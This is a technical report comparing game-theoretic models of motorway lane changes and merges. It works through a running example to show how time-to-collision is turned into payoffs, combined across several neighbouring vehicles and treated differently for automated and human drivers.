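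A two-dimensional TTC does not assume that the vehicles share a lane. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) defines it as the time until the rectangular outlines of two vehicles first overlap if both keep their speed and heading. This works well for reviewing lane changes already under way, but it is less useful to a driver who hasn't started steering. Vehicles on parallel headings in separate lanes never overlap, so the measure would show no danger from the lag vehicle until the subject vehicle began to turn towards it.

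### Which check decides each action

The subject driver in the running example has several options, and a different neighbour limits each of them.

| Subject driver's action | Deciding check |
|---|---|
| **Merge now** | Lag vehicle, 4 s |
| **Wait at 25 m/s** | Current-lane leader, 5 s |
| **Wait and slow to 20 m/s** | Current-lane follower, 2.5 s once the subject vehicle has slowed |
| **Pass the target-lane leader and merge ahead of it** | Current-lane leader, 5 s |

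At the present speeds, the lane-changing car would take almost 20 seconds to pass the target-lane leader, and it would reach the current-lane leader long before then. Accelerating would shorten both times.

Merging and waiting look similarly dangerous, with times-to-collision of 4 and 5 seconds. But a subject driver who waits can avoid the current-lane leader alone, by braking slightly harder than 0.5 m/s², while one who merges depends on the lag driver to brake at about 0.6 m/s².

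### What published models check

*Pay to change lanes* (Lin, Li and Jabari, 2019) describes the typical lane-changing game as one between the lane changer and the lag vehicle. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) lists earlier models in which the lag driver chooses whether to yield, chooses between accelerating and yielding, or chooses among accelerating, decelerating and changing lanes.

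A vehicle can affect the game without being a player. Chung and colleagues studied 7,636 lane changes recorded by Waymo's automated cars. Their players are the lane changer and the lag vehicle, but both drivers also observe the target-lane leader's relative speed before deciding. Kita's early merging game also had two players, but its payoffs depended on five vehicles. By contrast, Lin and colleagues calculate payoffs from the value of the time each driver saves, and give both drivers a large fixed penalty, regardless of how far back the lag vehicle is, if one changes lanes and the other does not give way.

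*HCOMC* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) names six key vehicles around a merge onto a two-lane highway, but its lane-changing game is between one vehicle and its follower in the adjacent lane. It checks for collisions separately, by testing whether the outlines of the ramp vehicle and surrounding vehicles would cross on each possible path. The non-cooperative game in *Trust-MARL* (2025) also involves only the merging vehicle and its new follower.

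In *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model*, Kang and Rakha let the subject driver change lanes, wait for the lag vehicle to pass, or overtake and merge further ahead. The safety payoff for changing lanes is the average of a score for the target-lane leader and one for the lag vehicle. The payoff for waiting depends only on the lag vehicle, and the payoff for overtaking only on the target-lane leader. None of the three includes the current-lane leader, although in the running example that vehicle determines how safe it is to wait or overtake. This omission does no harm when the acceleration lane is otherwise empty, but it matters when ramp vehicles arrive in groups, as they often do.

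Kang and Rakha do include an obstacle ahead in the current lane: the end of the acceleration lane, which they treat as an imaginary stopped vehicle. The payoff for changing lanes rises once the remaining distance is shorter than the safe spacing behind a stopped vehicle. With 150 metres of lane left, the running example's subject vehicle would be 6 seconds from this imaginary vehicle, but it would still reach the real vehicle 25 metres ahead first.

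Nour, Sarkar and Zaki (2026), in *Planning Autonomous Vehicle Maneuvering in Work Zones Through Game-Theoretic Trajectory Generation*, consider vehicles that have to leave a closed lane. At each time step, their program selects the nearest vehicle behind the subject vehicle in the target lane as the other player. They include only one other player to save computation and to focus on the interaction they consider most critical. Their safety payoff uses the distance between the two planned paths, and they use TTC only to evaluate the results. They list adding the target-lane leader as future work. In the running example, the leader would matter because it prevents the subject vehicle from matching the lag vehicle's speed and forces the lag driver to brake in any case.

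### When the lag driver changes lane

The lag driver can also move to the next lane, as in Kita's game. Kang and Rakha left this option out because motorway drivers who move over generally do so upstream, before any interaction with the merging vehicle. In *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations*, Holley, D'sa and colleagues (2024) measured how often lag drivers change lanes, using about 27 hours of laser-scanner recordings from on-ramps in the United States and 14 hours of data from German motorways. They kept lag vehicles that spent more than 5 seconds within 60 metres of a merging vehicle. Of these 4,113 vehicles, 135 (3.3%) changed lanes, with shares of 2.3% in the American data and 7.8% in the German data. Drivers who moved over early may not have met the 5-second condition, so the figures describe late reactions and probably understate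 how often drivers make room this way.

A lag driver who moves over has to deal with traffic in the next lane, so Holley and colleagues set up a game between the lag driver and the driver behind in the passing lane, who can yield or not. The merging vehicle is not a player, but it affects the game through the acceleration the lag driver would need to stay in lane. The lag driver's payoff is a weighted sum of that driver's acceleration and three braking rates, one for each pair of vehicles that could collide. They calculate each rate as the squared closing speed divided by the gap. For the lag and subject vehicles in the running example, this gives 1.25 m/s², twice the steady braking that would just avoid contact.

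Holley and colleagues compared the game with MOBIL, a standard lane-changing rule based on accelerations. With a single set of weights, neither reproduced both behaviours. On held-out test data, the game correctly predicted 80% of the lane changers but only 65.5% of those who stayed in lane, while MOBIL correctly predicted 20% and 91.6%. When they fitted separate weights to each group, the game reached 95% for lane changers and 97.2% for the rest, against 85% and 99.2% for MOBIL. The test data contained only about 40 lane changers, so the game's 10-point advantage in that group amounts to about four drivers. The separate weights can't predict what a given driver will do, because choosing the right set requires knowing whether that driver will change lanes. Holley and colleagues intend them for simulation, where they can give 3.3% of drivers the lane-changing weights.

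### Combining several times-to-collision

A model that checks more than one neighbour has to combine the results before it can compare actions. Three variations on the running example show how much the method of combining them matters. In each, the subject vehicle merges and its TTC with the lag vehicle is 4 seconds. Only the target-lane leader's speed differs. The last column gives the average of the inverse TTCs, converted back to seconds.

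| Target-lane leader's speed | Leader TTC | Lag TTC | Minimum | Average | Average of inverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **23 m/s** | 15 s | 4 s | 4 s | 9.5 s | 6.3 s |
| **24.5 m/s** | 60 s | 4 s | 4 s | 32 s | 7.5 s |
| **17.5 m/s** | 4 s | 4 s | 4 s | 4 s | 4 s |

The minimum is the most cautious of the three, but it is the same in every row, so it doesn't distinguish one danger from two. At 17.5 m/s the subject driver is trapped, because braking for the leader brings the lag vehicle closer and accelerating away from the lag vehicle brings the leader closer. The minimum also doesn't show which neighbour produced it. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* measures the risk of a whole lane change by the lowest two-dimensional TTC to any surrounding vehicle. This minimum was below 2 seconds in 41% of lane changes made after encountering a crash, compared with 16% of other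 mandatory changes and 9% of discretionary ones. These percentages don't show whether drivers in the first group were cutting in front of lag vehicles or passing close to something in their own lane.

In a plain average, a long TTC for one vehicle can mask a short TTC for another, as it did with separate encounters. When the leader speeds up by 1.5 m/s, the average TTC rises from 9.5 to 32 seconds. Averaging the inverse TTCs is better, but including a leader that poses no danger still halves the lag vehicle's inverse TTC, so 4 seconds becomes 8. Kang and Rakha convert each neighbour's values into a bounded score before averaging, which prevents a very long TTC from dominating, but a good score for the leader can still offset a bad one for the lag vehicle.

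Adding the inverses avoids this dilution because a harmless leader adds nothing. The trapped driver's total is 0.5 per second, twice the value for the lag vehicle alone. However, five neighbours that are each 20 seconds from collision give the same total as one that is 4 seconds from collision, even though five slow approaches are much easier to handle.

A weighted sum lets the modeller choose how much each neighbour counts, or fit the weights to observed choices. Fitted weights describe what drivers responded to, which may not be what endangered them, and they can be unstable. In Holley and colleagues' fit to drivers who stayed in lane, the weight on the braking forced on the vehicle behind in the passing lane is about 43 times the weight on the braking needed for the lag driver's own leader. In their fit to drivers who changed lanes, the leader's weight is more than four times the other.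 Jula and colleagues avoid this problem by setting a minimum spacing for each neighbour and requiring the lane change to satisfy all four. A safe neighbour then can't make up for a dangerous one, but the driver has no way to choose when every option, including waiting, fails a check.

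## Turning time-to-collision into a payoff

In the running example, merging gives a TTC of 4 seconds to the lag vehicle, and waiting gives 5 seconds to the current-lane leader. A payoff must also include travel time and sometimes comfort, so the modeller has to convert TTC to a common scale. The choice of conversion can reverse a driver's decision even when the gaps and speeds stay the same.

### Why raw time-to-collision makes a poor payoff

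Suppose a modeller added TTC to the seconds of travel time that an action saves. With the lag vehicle 20 metres back, a closing speed of 0.5 m/s gives a TTC of 40 seconds, and 0.1 m/s gives 200 seconds. Few drivers would notice the difference, but in this payoff it would count as much as saving 160 seconds of travel time. TTC also goes to infinity as the speeds become equal, which makes expected payoffs unusable. In a mixed equilibrium, each player averages over what the other might do, and even a 1% chance of an infinite payoff makes that average infinite.

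Travel time and TTC are both measured in seconds, but a second of each isn't equally valuable. The value of an extra second of TTC also depends on the current TTC. Raising TTC from 1 second to 2 could prevent a crash, while raising it from 60 to 61 makes almost no difference to safety. A good safety payoff should therefore be steep at short TTCs and nearly flat at long ones.

The shape of the payoff matters when the modeller adds a payoff for time, averages over several neighbours or lets drivers be unsure what others will do. Otherwise, any score that falls as TTC falls ranks the actions in the same order. If merging leads to a TTC of either 1 second or 15 seconds, with equal probability, averaging the raw values makes it look twice as safe as a guaranteed 4 seconds, while averaging the inverses makes it look about twice as dangerous.

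### Inverse time-to-collision and bounded scores

The simplest fix is to use the inverse TTC as a penalty. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Liu, 2026) does this in a forced-merge game with nine players: the merging vehicle, and four vehicles ahead of it and four behind in the target lane. When two vehicles in the same lane have nearly equal speeds, the penalty depends on the distance between them instead, so the earlier 5-metre cut-in at equal speeds still counts as dangerous.

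Yan and Liu chose their payoffs to make the game a Markov potential game. In such a game, when one player alone changes strategy, one function changes by exactly as much as that player's total payoff. A pure equilibrium then always exists, and their learning method converges to an equilibrium. For this, they require the term that scores a pair of vehicles to be the same for both, which suits a collision penalty. Their TTC uses the absolute difference between the two speeds, so a leader pulling away at 5 m/s brings the same penalty as one that the follower is approaching at 5 m/s. Symmetry doesn't require the absolute value, because the rate at which the gap closes is also the same for both vehicles.

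Modellers can also derive the formula from driving data. *NOVA* (2026) uses symbolic regression, an automated search for formulas that fit the data, and the resulting formula for the choice to change lanes includes inverse TTC to the current-lane leader. The coefficient is 5.99 for moving left and 5.68 for moving right. At the running example's TTC of 5 seconds, the term adds about 1.2 to the appeal of moving left, and at 20 seconds it would add 0.3. Both coefficients are positive, so a shorter TTC to the leader makes leaving the lane more appealing. The formula represents danger in the target lane by the inverse of the gap, without the closing speed.

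For car-following, the search in *NOVA* picked the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) of TTC. Tanh always lies between −1 and 1. It is steepest near zero and flattens at both ends, so all very long TTCs score close to 1.

### Penalties below a threshold

Another approach is to penalize TTC only below a threshold. *Z-Merge* (2025), a study of on-ramp merging, gives a vehicle a penalty of −exp(−TTC) when its TTC to the vehicle ahead is 1.2 seconds or less. The penalty jumps from 0 to −0.30 at the threshold and approaches −1, the penalty for a collision, as TTC goes to zero. Because TTC is measured to the vehicle ahead, a short TTC between a merging vehicle and the lag vehicle penalizes the lag vehicle.

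The penalty in *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) is (TTC ÷ 4)² − 1 below 4 seconds and zero above. *Safe and Efficient Lane-Changing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) sums the squared shortfall (the threshold minus TTC) over the whole manoeuvre and all surrounding vehicles. The table compares these penalties with inverse TTC and a version of tanh that crosses zero at 3 seconds. For a fair comparison, the table also uses a 4-second threshold for the squared shortfall.

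| Conversion | TTC 1 s | TTC 2 s | TTC 3 s | TTC 4 s | TTC 15 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **−1 ÷ TTC** | −1.00 | −0.50 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.07 |
| **tanh(TTC ÷ 3 − 1)** | −0.58 | −0.32 | 0 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| **−exp(−TTC), up to 1.2 s** | −0.37 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **(TTC ÷ 4)² − 1, below 4 s** | −0.94 | −0.75 | −0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| **−(4 − TTC)², below 4 s** | −9 | −4 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The penalties in the last two rows have the same threshold, but as TTC falls, the first flattens and the second steepens. With (TTC ÷ 4)² − 1, a drop from 4 seconds to 3 adds 0.44 to the penalty, while a drop from 1 second to 0, where the danger is greatest, adds only 0.06. With the squared shortfall, the same two drops add 1 and 7. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* compensates for the flattening with a separate penalty of −50 for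 a collision, and warns that the controller can still cause collisions despite the TTC penalty, particularly early in training.

All three threshold penalties are zero both for merging with a time-to-collision of 4 seconds and for waiting with one of 5 seconds. The choice would then depend on the rest of the payoff, and a driver who saves time by merging would merge.

### Ji and Levinson's crash cost and the social gap

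Ji and Levinson convert TTC into money. If the vehicle behind is faster, they set the probability of a crash to exp(−(TTC ÷ 1.5)²), where 1.5 seconds is an assumed average reaction time. Otherwise, they set it to zero. They multiply this probability by a crash cost that depends on the vehicles' masses and speeds, then add the cost of extra travel time, valued at $25 an hour. A scale factor of 0.00032, calibrated against 744 lane changes on US Highway 101, makes crash costs comparable to time costs.

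If a crash would cost $1 million, the scale factor reduces that to $320. For a driver who gives equal weight to crashes and time, a TTC of 5 seconds then carries the same penalty as 0.7 seconds of travel. The penalty rises to 38 seconds of travel at a TTC of 4 seconds and 14 minutes at 3 seconds. The formula is smooth, but it behaves almost like a threshold between 3 and 5 seconds, and the threshold's position depends on the assumed reaction time. If that were 2 seconds instead of 1.5, the running example's merge at a TTC of 4 seconds would also carry a penalty of 14 minutes.

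Ji and Levinson use this payoff to compare two ways of choosing. User-optimal drivers each minimise their own cost, which leads to a Nash equilibrium, while social-optimal drivers minimise the total. The social gap is the extra cost of the user-optimal choice. In their simulation, the driver of a sedan travelling at 20 m/s wants to move into a lane where an SUV 15 to 30 metres ahead is travelling at 15 m/s. The running example is the reverse, with a slower merging car ahead of a faster through car, and they leave that case for future work.

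When the initial distance was below 19.2 metres, the game had no pure equilibrium, so the drivers chose at random between their actions, which sometimes produced an expensive outcome. Between 19.2 and 22.8 metres, the aggressive choice lowered the individual's cost but raised the total cost. Beyond 22.8 metres, the two solutions were nearly the same, with the merging car changing lanes and the through car not yielding. The largest social gap was $0.0031, the value of 0.45 seconds of one person's time. When the merging car started at 22 m/s, the largest gap fell to $0.0018.

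Ji and Levinson suggest closing the gap by charging drivers for inappropriate lane changes or by programming automated vehicles to account for it. A charge equal to the gap would be a third of a cent per lane change, though the simulation leaves out the congestion lane changes can cause.

Their factor for driving style also seems to work backwards. It multiplies the crash cost, and the rest of the weight goes to time. The driver they call aggressive has a factor of 0.6 and the polite one 0.4, so as printed, the aggressive driver gives more weight to crashes than the polite one does.

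### Kang and Rakha's merging game

In *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model*, Kang and Rakha combine TTC with time headway. Their earlier payoffs used several variables with different units, which they explain can produce a trivial equilibrium when the variables are correlated. The 2020 version therefore uses only unitless numbers. They include headway because Vogel distinguishes between potential and imminent danger. A safety payoff based on headway alone, as in the 2018 game by Yu, Tseng and Langari, ignores the speed of the vehicle ahead.

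The subject driver can change lanes, wait or overtake, and the lag driver can yield or block, which gives six possible outcomes. Each driver chooses without seeing the other's choice. Kang and Rakha classify three of the outcomes as cooperative: change and yield, wait and block, and overtake and yield. Wait and block is cooperative because the lag vehicle passes and the subject vehicle merges behind it, as both drivers intended.

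For each pair of vehicles that would follow one another in the target lane, they calculate a safety score:

score = ½ × [tanh(TTC ÷ t − 1) + tanh(headway ÷ t − 1)]

Here t, the safe time, is 3 seconds, following a rule recommended by the US National Safety Council, or the time the subject vehicle needs to reach the end of the acceleration lane at its present speed, whichever is shorter. Each half of the score is negative when its time is shorter than t and positive when it is longer. If the vehicle behind isn't faster, the TTC half is set to 1, the value it approaches as the closing speed falls to zero, so the score doesn't jump when the speeds become equal.

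The running example now starts at the beginning of a 250-metre acceleration lane, with vehicles 4.8 metres long, as in Kang and Rakha's sensitivity analysis. The subject vehicle would take 10 seconds to reach the end of the lane at 25 m/s, so t is 3 seconds. Kang and Rakha measure headway from the front of one vehicle to the front of the next, which adds a vehicle length to the gap. The subject vehicle's headway behind the target-lane leader is 34.8 ÷ 25 = 1.39 seconds, and the lag vehicle's headway is 24.8 ÷ 30 = 0.83 seconds.

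| Pair | TTC | TTC half | Headway | Headway half | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target-lane leader and subject vehicle** | 15 s | tanh(4) = 1.00 | 1.39 s | tanh(−0.54) = −0.49 | 0.25 |
| **Subject vehicle and lag vehicle** | 4 s | tanh(0.33) = 0.32 | 0.83 s | tanh(−0.72) = −0.62 | −0.15 |

The safety payoffs follow from these two scores.

| Action | Safety payoff | Running example |
|---|---|---|
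| **Subject driver changes lanes** | Average of the leader score and the lag score | 0.05 |
| **Subject driver waits** | Lag score with its sign reversed | 0.15 |
| **Subject driver overtakes** | Leader score with its sign reversed | −0.25 |
| **Lag driver yields** | Lag score | −0.15 |
| **Lag driver blocks** | Lag score with its sign reversed | 0.15 |

On safety alone, the subject driver does best by waiting and the lag driver does best by blocking, whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is wait and block. The headway half of the score causes this result. If the score used only TTC, the lag score would be 0.32, changing lanes would be worth 0.66 and waiting −0.32, and the lag driver would prefer to yield.

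Because of the sign reversal, waiting gets a high payoff only when changing lanes would be dangerous. If the lag vehicle were several hundred metres back, its score would be close to 1 and the payoff for waiting would approach −1, although waiting would be safe. These payoffs rank the available gaps but are a poor measure of how dangerous each action is. The lag vehicle also has more weight than the leader in the choice between changing lanes and waiting. Changing lanes has the higher payoff only if the leader score plus three times the lag score is above zero, and here that sum is −0.19.

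### Fitted constants and the end of the lane

The full payoffs multiply these safety terms by coefficients and add constants, all of which Kang and Rakha fit to observed merges. Each payoff also includes a random error with a standard deviation of 1, which is large compared with the 0.10 difference between the safety terms for waiting and changing lanes. If the safety terms had a coefficient of 1 and the payoffs included only those terms and the error, waiting would have the higher payoff only 53% of the time.

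In the running example, the equilibrium is change and yield when the model uses the coefficients for the one-shot game and the forced-merging payoff (described below) is zero. The safety terms favour wait and block, but the constants outweigh them. If the safety coefficients were 1, the constants would have to favour changing lanes by more than 0.10 and yielding by more than 0.30 to outweigh the safety terms.

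Kang and Rakha fitted the coefficients to 685 observations from the congested morning peak on US Highway 101 in Los Angeles. The speeds in the running example, 23 to 30 m/s, lie outside those data. The constants probably reflect how often drivers merged and yielded in slow traffic, and the model applies them to a motorway merge where the lag vehicle is approaching at 30 m/s. The prediction of change and yield is therefore an extrapolation and is not evidence that the merge is safe.

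The forced-merging payoff is the part of the lane-changing payoff that rises near the end of the acceleration lane. It is zero at the start of the lane. Once the remaining distance drops below the safe spacing, the payoff is the shortfall divided by the safe spacing, squared, so it rises from 0 to 1 as the remaining distance falls to zero.

The printed formula sets the safe spacing to the largest of two car-following distances and the length of the acceleration lane. A 250-metre lane is longer than both distances at any ordinary speed, so the payoff starts to rise as soon as the vehicle enters the lane and reaches 0.64 with 50 metres left. Kang and Rakha also write that faster vehicles get a larger payoff, which would make more sense if the lane length were an upper limit on the safe spacing. In that case, a subject vehicle at 25 m/s that can brake at 3 m/s² would have a safe spacing of about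 110 metres and a payoff of 0.30 with 50 metres left.

The end of the lane also affects the safety payoffs through t. With 50 metres left and the same gaps and speeds, t falls from 3 seconds to 2, which raises the lag score from −0.15 to 0.12 and the leader score from 0.25 to 0.35. Changing lanes is now worth 0.23 and waiting −0.12, so safety alone favours changing lanes, and the lag driver's safety payoff favours yielding. The subject driver's safer choice switches from waiting to changing lanes when about 70 metres remain.

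The danger between the two vehicles has not changed, but the model counts the subject driver's urgency twice, in the forced-merging payoff and in the definition of a safe time. It also makes the lag driver feel safer because another driver is running out of road. Real lag drivers may well be more willing to yield near the end of a ramp, but courtesy or the expectation of a forced merge would explain that better than lower risk.

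Another weakness is that the score stays positive whenever the lag vehicle isn't faster than the subject vehicle, however small the gap. The TTC half is then 1 and the headway half can't fall below tanh(−1), or −0.76, so adding headway lowers the score, but never below 0.12. If the subject vehicle cuts in 5 metres ahead of the lag vehicle at 30 m/s, the lag score is 0.14, and the safety payoff is higher for yielding than for blocking.

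### Accumulating payoffs over repeated games

Kang and Rakha's game repeats every half second until the merge is complete or the neighbouring vehicles change, for example because the lag vehicle has passed. In each round, the drivers compare the total payoff for each pair of actions over all rounds so far, weighting each round by a rate factor raised to the number of rounds before it. With a factor of 1.4, the weights are 1, 1.4, 1.96 and so on. After many rounds, the latest one makes up 29% of the total weight, and the latest three make up 64%. With a factor of 1, all rounds would count equally, so the latest of ten would make up 10%.

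Accumulating payoffs over rounds is meant to stop drivers from changing their minds over small fluctuations. Suppose the subject driver has preferred waiting by 0.10 in every round for some time, and noise in the speed measurements makes changing lanes look better by 0.20 for one round. In a one-shot game, the driver would switch at once and then switch back. With a factor of 1.4, the accumulated preference for waiting falls but stays positive, so the driver keeps waiting. If changing lanes still looks better by 0.20 in the next round, the driver switches, about half a second later than in the one-shot game.

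### Present and predicted time-to-collision

In Kang and Rakha's game, the safety payoff for changing lanes is 0.05 whether the lag driver yields or blocks, and only the fitted coefficients differ between the two outcomes. The payoff uses the gaps and speeds at the moment of decision, although the danger depends mainly on what the lag driver does next. It therefore has no separate penalty for a crash with a lag driver who refuses to make room. The coefficients would have to supply that penalty, but there are few observations to fit them to because drivers rarely compete for a gap in this way.

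The alternative is to predict where the vehicles will be after each pair of actions and calculate TTC from those positions. Suppose the subject vehicle merges and keeps its speed, and the modeller looks 2 seconds ahead. If the lag driver yields by braking at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks to 14 metres and the closing speed falls to 1 m/s. If the lag driver blocks by maintaining speed, the gap shrinks to 10 metres and the closing speed stays at 5 m/s. The table applies the same score to these values.

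| | Lag driver yields | Lag driver blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **Lag TTC now** | 4 s | 4 s |
| **Lag TTC after 2 seconds** | 14 s | 2 s |
| **Safety payoff for changing lanes, from present values** | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Safety payoff for changing lanes, from predicted values** | 0.21 | −0.13 |

With the predicted values, the subject driver's payoff depends on the lag driver's choice, as it should in a game. However, the modeller has to decide how hard a yielding driver brakes. If the lag driver brakes at 1 m/s² instead of 2, the predicted TTC is 4 seconds, the same as the current value. At 2.5 m/s², the speeds match after 2 seconds and TTC is infinite. The prediction also depends on how far ahead the modeller looks. Kang and Rakha used an expected spacing, based on speeds and accelerations, in an earlier version of their game.

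For each manoeuvre open to the two drivers, Nour and colleagues' program generates a set of possible paths covering the next 6 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. It then builds a payoff table with an entry for every pair of paths. The safety payoff is zero if the vehicles would collide and rises to 1 as the smallest distance between the paths grows. The vehicles follow the equilibrium paths for 2 seconds, and then the program solves the game again from their new positions, which limits the effect of a wrong prediction about the other driver.

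*An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) goes to the opposite extreme from Kang and Rakha. The safety term in its merging game is the absolute value of the sum of the two vehicles' average accelerations. If one vehicle speeds up at 1 m/s² and the other slows down at 1 m/s², the term is zero. If both speed up or both slow down at that rate, it is 2, and the model penalises both drivers. The term captures the conflict when both drivers push forward or both hang back, but it is the same whether they are 5 metres apart or 100.

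*Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compares TTC at intersections with the time the vehicle needs to finish crossing. It relaxes this test when another road user's choice means that the conflicting vehicle will probably have to yield. The same idea would suit lane changes. A TTC of 4 seconds is too short for a lane change that takes 5 seconds but long enough for one that takes 3.5, and a fixed threshold would treat the two the same.

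### Time-to-collision as a limit outside the payoff

When safety is one term in a weighted sum, a large enough gain in the other terms can make up for danger. Nour and colleagues add three payoffs, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights of 5 for safety, 2 for progress and 3 for smooth traffic. A pair of paths that ends in a collision can score up to 5 points, as many as a perfectly safe pair that scores nothing on progress and traffic. In practice, a collision would rarely score so well on the other two terms, but the formula allows it.

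A hard limit prevents this trade-off by removing dangerous actions before the driver compares payoffs. Yan and Liu use one alongside their inverse-TTC penalty. A vehicle in the target lane may choose only accelerations that keep its TTC to the vehicles directly ahead and behind above 3 seconds. The limit doesn't apply to the merging vehicle, so the payoffs alone determine when it merges.

*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) also combines a safety reward with a filter on lorries' lane changes. The filter blocks a lane change unless the lorry has enough space to the leader in its current lane while leaving that lane, to the leader in the target lane throughout the manoeuvre, and to the lag vehicle on entry. Since the filter checks the gap to the lag vehicle only at entry, the required gap must be large enough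 to allow for any closing afterwards.

A TTC penalty can be redundant when a limit uses the same threshold. *Safe and Efficient Lane-Changing for Autonomous Vehicles* requires TTC on a safe path never to fall below a threshold, and it penalises a path only while TTC is below that threshold. A path that meets the requirement therefore never incurs the penalty, which matters only if the planner also considers paths that break the limit.

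Planners sometimes have to consider such paths, because another driver's actions can put a vehicle beyond the limit. Suppose a car cuts in and leaves a gap of 10 metres with a closing speed of 5 m/s, a TTC of 2 seconds. Even if the following vehicle brakes at 9.81 m/s², the hardest braking in Yan and Liu's model, it takes 0.2 seconds to get TTC back above 3 seconds. During that time no available action satisfies the limit, so the designer also needs a rule for choosing among forbidden actions, such as a penalty that keeps growing as TTC falls.

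Limits are also hard to use in a game, because the danger of merging depends on both drivers and each controls only one vehicle. A limit of 3 seconds on the present TTC would allow the subject vehicle in the running example to merge, even if the lag driver then blocked. If the same limit applied to the TTC predicted after 2 seconds, it would allow merge and yield (14 seconds) and forbid merge and block (2 seconds). But the subject driver chooses only whether to merge, not whether the lag driver yields. A cautious designer would forbid merging unless it is safe even when the lag driver blocks, and the vehicle might then never find a gap in dense traffic.

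The large fixed penalty in the game by Lin and colleagues leaves the subject driver free to merge. In the invented merging game from the start of the report, it corresponds to replacing the −8 for merge-and-block with a much larger loss, such as −1,000. Merge-and-yield and wait-and-block are both still pure equilibria, and in the mixed equilibrium the chance of merge-and-block falls from one in twelve to about one in 125,000. However, the subject driver is now willing to merge only if the lag driver has at least a 99.6% chance of yielding, up from 67%. A very large penalty therefore works much like the cautious limit unless the subject driver is almost certain that the lag driver will make room.

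## When one driver is automated and the other is human

Suppose the subject vehicle in the running example is automated and a person is driving the lag vehicle. The automated vehicle measures the gap and closing speed directly and calculates a time-to-collision (TTC) of 4 seconds. The lag driver has only an impression that a car in the next lane is getting closer, and acts on it a moment later. *A review of vehicle lane change decisions in human–machine mixed driving environments* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) adds that experience and mood also influence human drivers, who signal with indicators, gestures and the horn instead of machine-readable messages. The two players therefore need different payoffs for the same TTC, and the automated vehicle has access only to its own.

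### What 4 seconds is worth to each driver

A driver's reaction delay uses up part of the TTC before braking starts. The table shows how hard a lag vehicle closing at 5 m/s must brake to just avoid contact if the subject vehicle merges and keeps its speed. The delays are assumed values for an automated vehicle, an attentive human driver and a distracted human driver.

| Delay before braking | Merge at TTC 4 s | Merge at TTC 2 s |
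|---|---|---|
| **0.5 s (automated)** | 0.7 m/s² | 1.7 m/s² |
| **1.5 s (attentive)** | 1.0 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² |
| **3 s (distracted)** | 2.5 m/s² | Collision |

At a time-to-collision of 4 seconds, an automated vehicle and an attentive human driver both need only gentle braking. At 2 seconds, the human has to brake very hard, but the automated vehicle still doesn't. A payoff that scores 2 seconds the same for both therefore overstates the danger when the lag vehicle is automated, or understates it when a person is driving.

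Human drivers also tend to underestimate TTCs longer than two or three seconds, so the lag driver may perceive the 4 seconds as 3. With the tanh formula from *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model*, this error lowers the TTC half of the safety score from 0.32 to 0. An automated vehicle that assumes the lag driver perceives the exact TTC would then predict the wrong payoff, even if it knew everything else about the driver.

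### How people merge with each other

Recorded traffic rarely includes the same two drivers meeting twice, so it can't be used to separate a driver's habits from the circumstances. In *Interactive Merging Behavior in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2022) therefore had pairs of people drive a simulated merge repeatedly. Each person saw both cars from above and controlled only the speed of one. Neither had right of way. The cars averaged 10 m/s and approached a point 50 metres ahead where their lanes joined. Each of the nine pairs drove 11 starting conditions ten times, and every condition would have ended in a collision if both drivers had kept their speed.

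The pairs took longest to resolve the conflict when the cars were level and equally fast. The usual TTC formula gives no value in that condition because there is neither a gap nor a closing speed, although the cars would collide at the merge point in 5 seconds. The conflict ended soonest when the speeds were equal but one car was ahead, which made it obvious who should go first. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that tools such as TTC are insufficient for analysing this kind of interaction, and propose measuring how much the relative speed would have to change for either car to go first safely.

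In *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023), the same researchers used these data to test a model that is not a game. They object that game models assume rational drivers who don't communicate. In their model, each driver has a plan and a belief about where the other car will be, which together give a probability of collision. The driver changes the plan when that probability exceeds a personal threshold, or when it has stayed low long enough to return to normal driving. With separate thresholds for each of the 18 drivers, the model reproduced how much most of them changed speed. Some drivers consistently did very little and left the other driver to resolve the conflict.

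People collided in 28 of the 990 trials, and the model's simulated drivers collided in 29. Some near-failures began when one driver changed strategy. In the simulations, for example, one car accelerated, the other braked to let it through, and then the first braked as well. An automated vehicle that recalculates its payoffs several times a second could cause the same confusion by switching between merging and waiting. The collision rate is a poor guide to motorways, because the participants could neither steer nor feel the car move, and a crash led only to a 20-second penalty.

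Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, in *Varying critical time to collision*, estimated the time to collision at which drivers become clearly uncomfortable. They used drone recordings of about 10,000 vehicles on a weaving section of a US expressway and a similar number at an intersection. They inferred discomfort from how rarely vehicles came within a given distance of each other, then measured how that distance grew with closing speed. The critical time was 3.98 seconds on the expressway. At the intersection, it was 2.40 seconds for vehicles on nearly parallel paths and 2.84 seconds for those on angled paths, which include turns and lane changes.

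A fixed threshold of 3 seconds would therefore be too short for the expressway drivers and too long for those at the intersection. It would also leave out the distance drivers keep even when the gap is not closing. If that distance were 5 metres, the same discomfort on the expressway would start at a TTC of 4.5 seconds when closing at 10 m/s, 5 seconds at 5 m/s and 9 seconds at 1 m/s. These estimates describe the spacing drivers usually keep, and Jiao and colleagues did not observe when individual drivers noticed or reacted to a danger.

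### Estimating the other driver's aggressiveness

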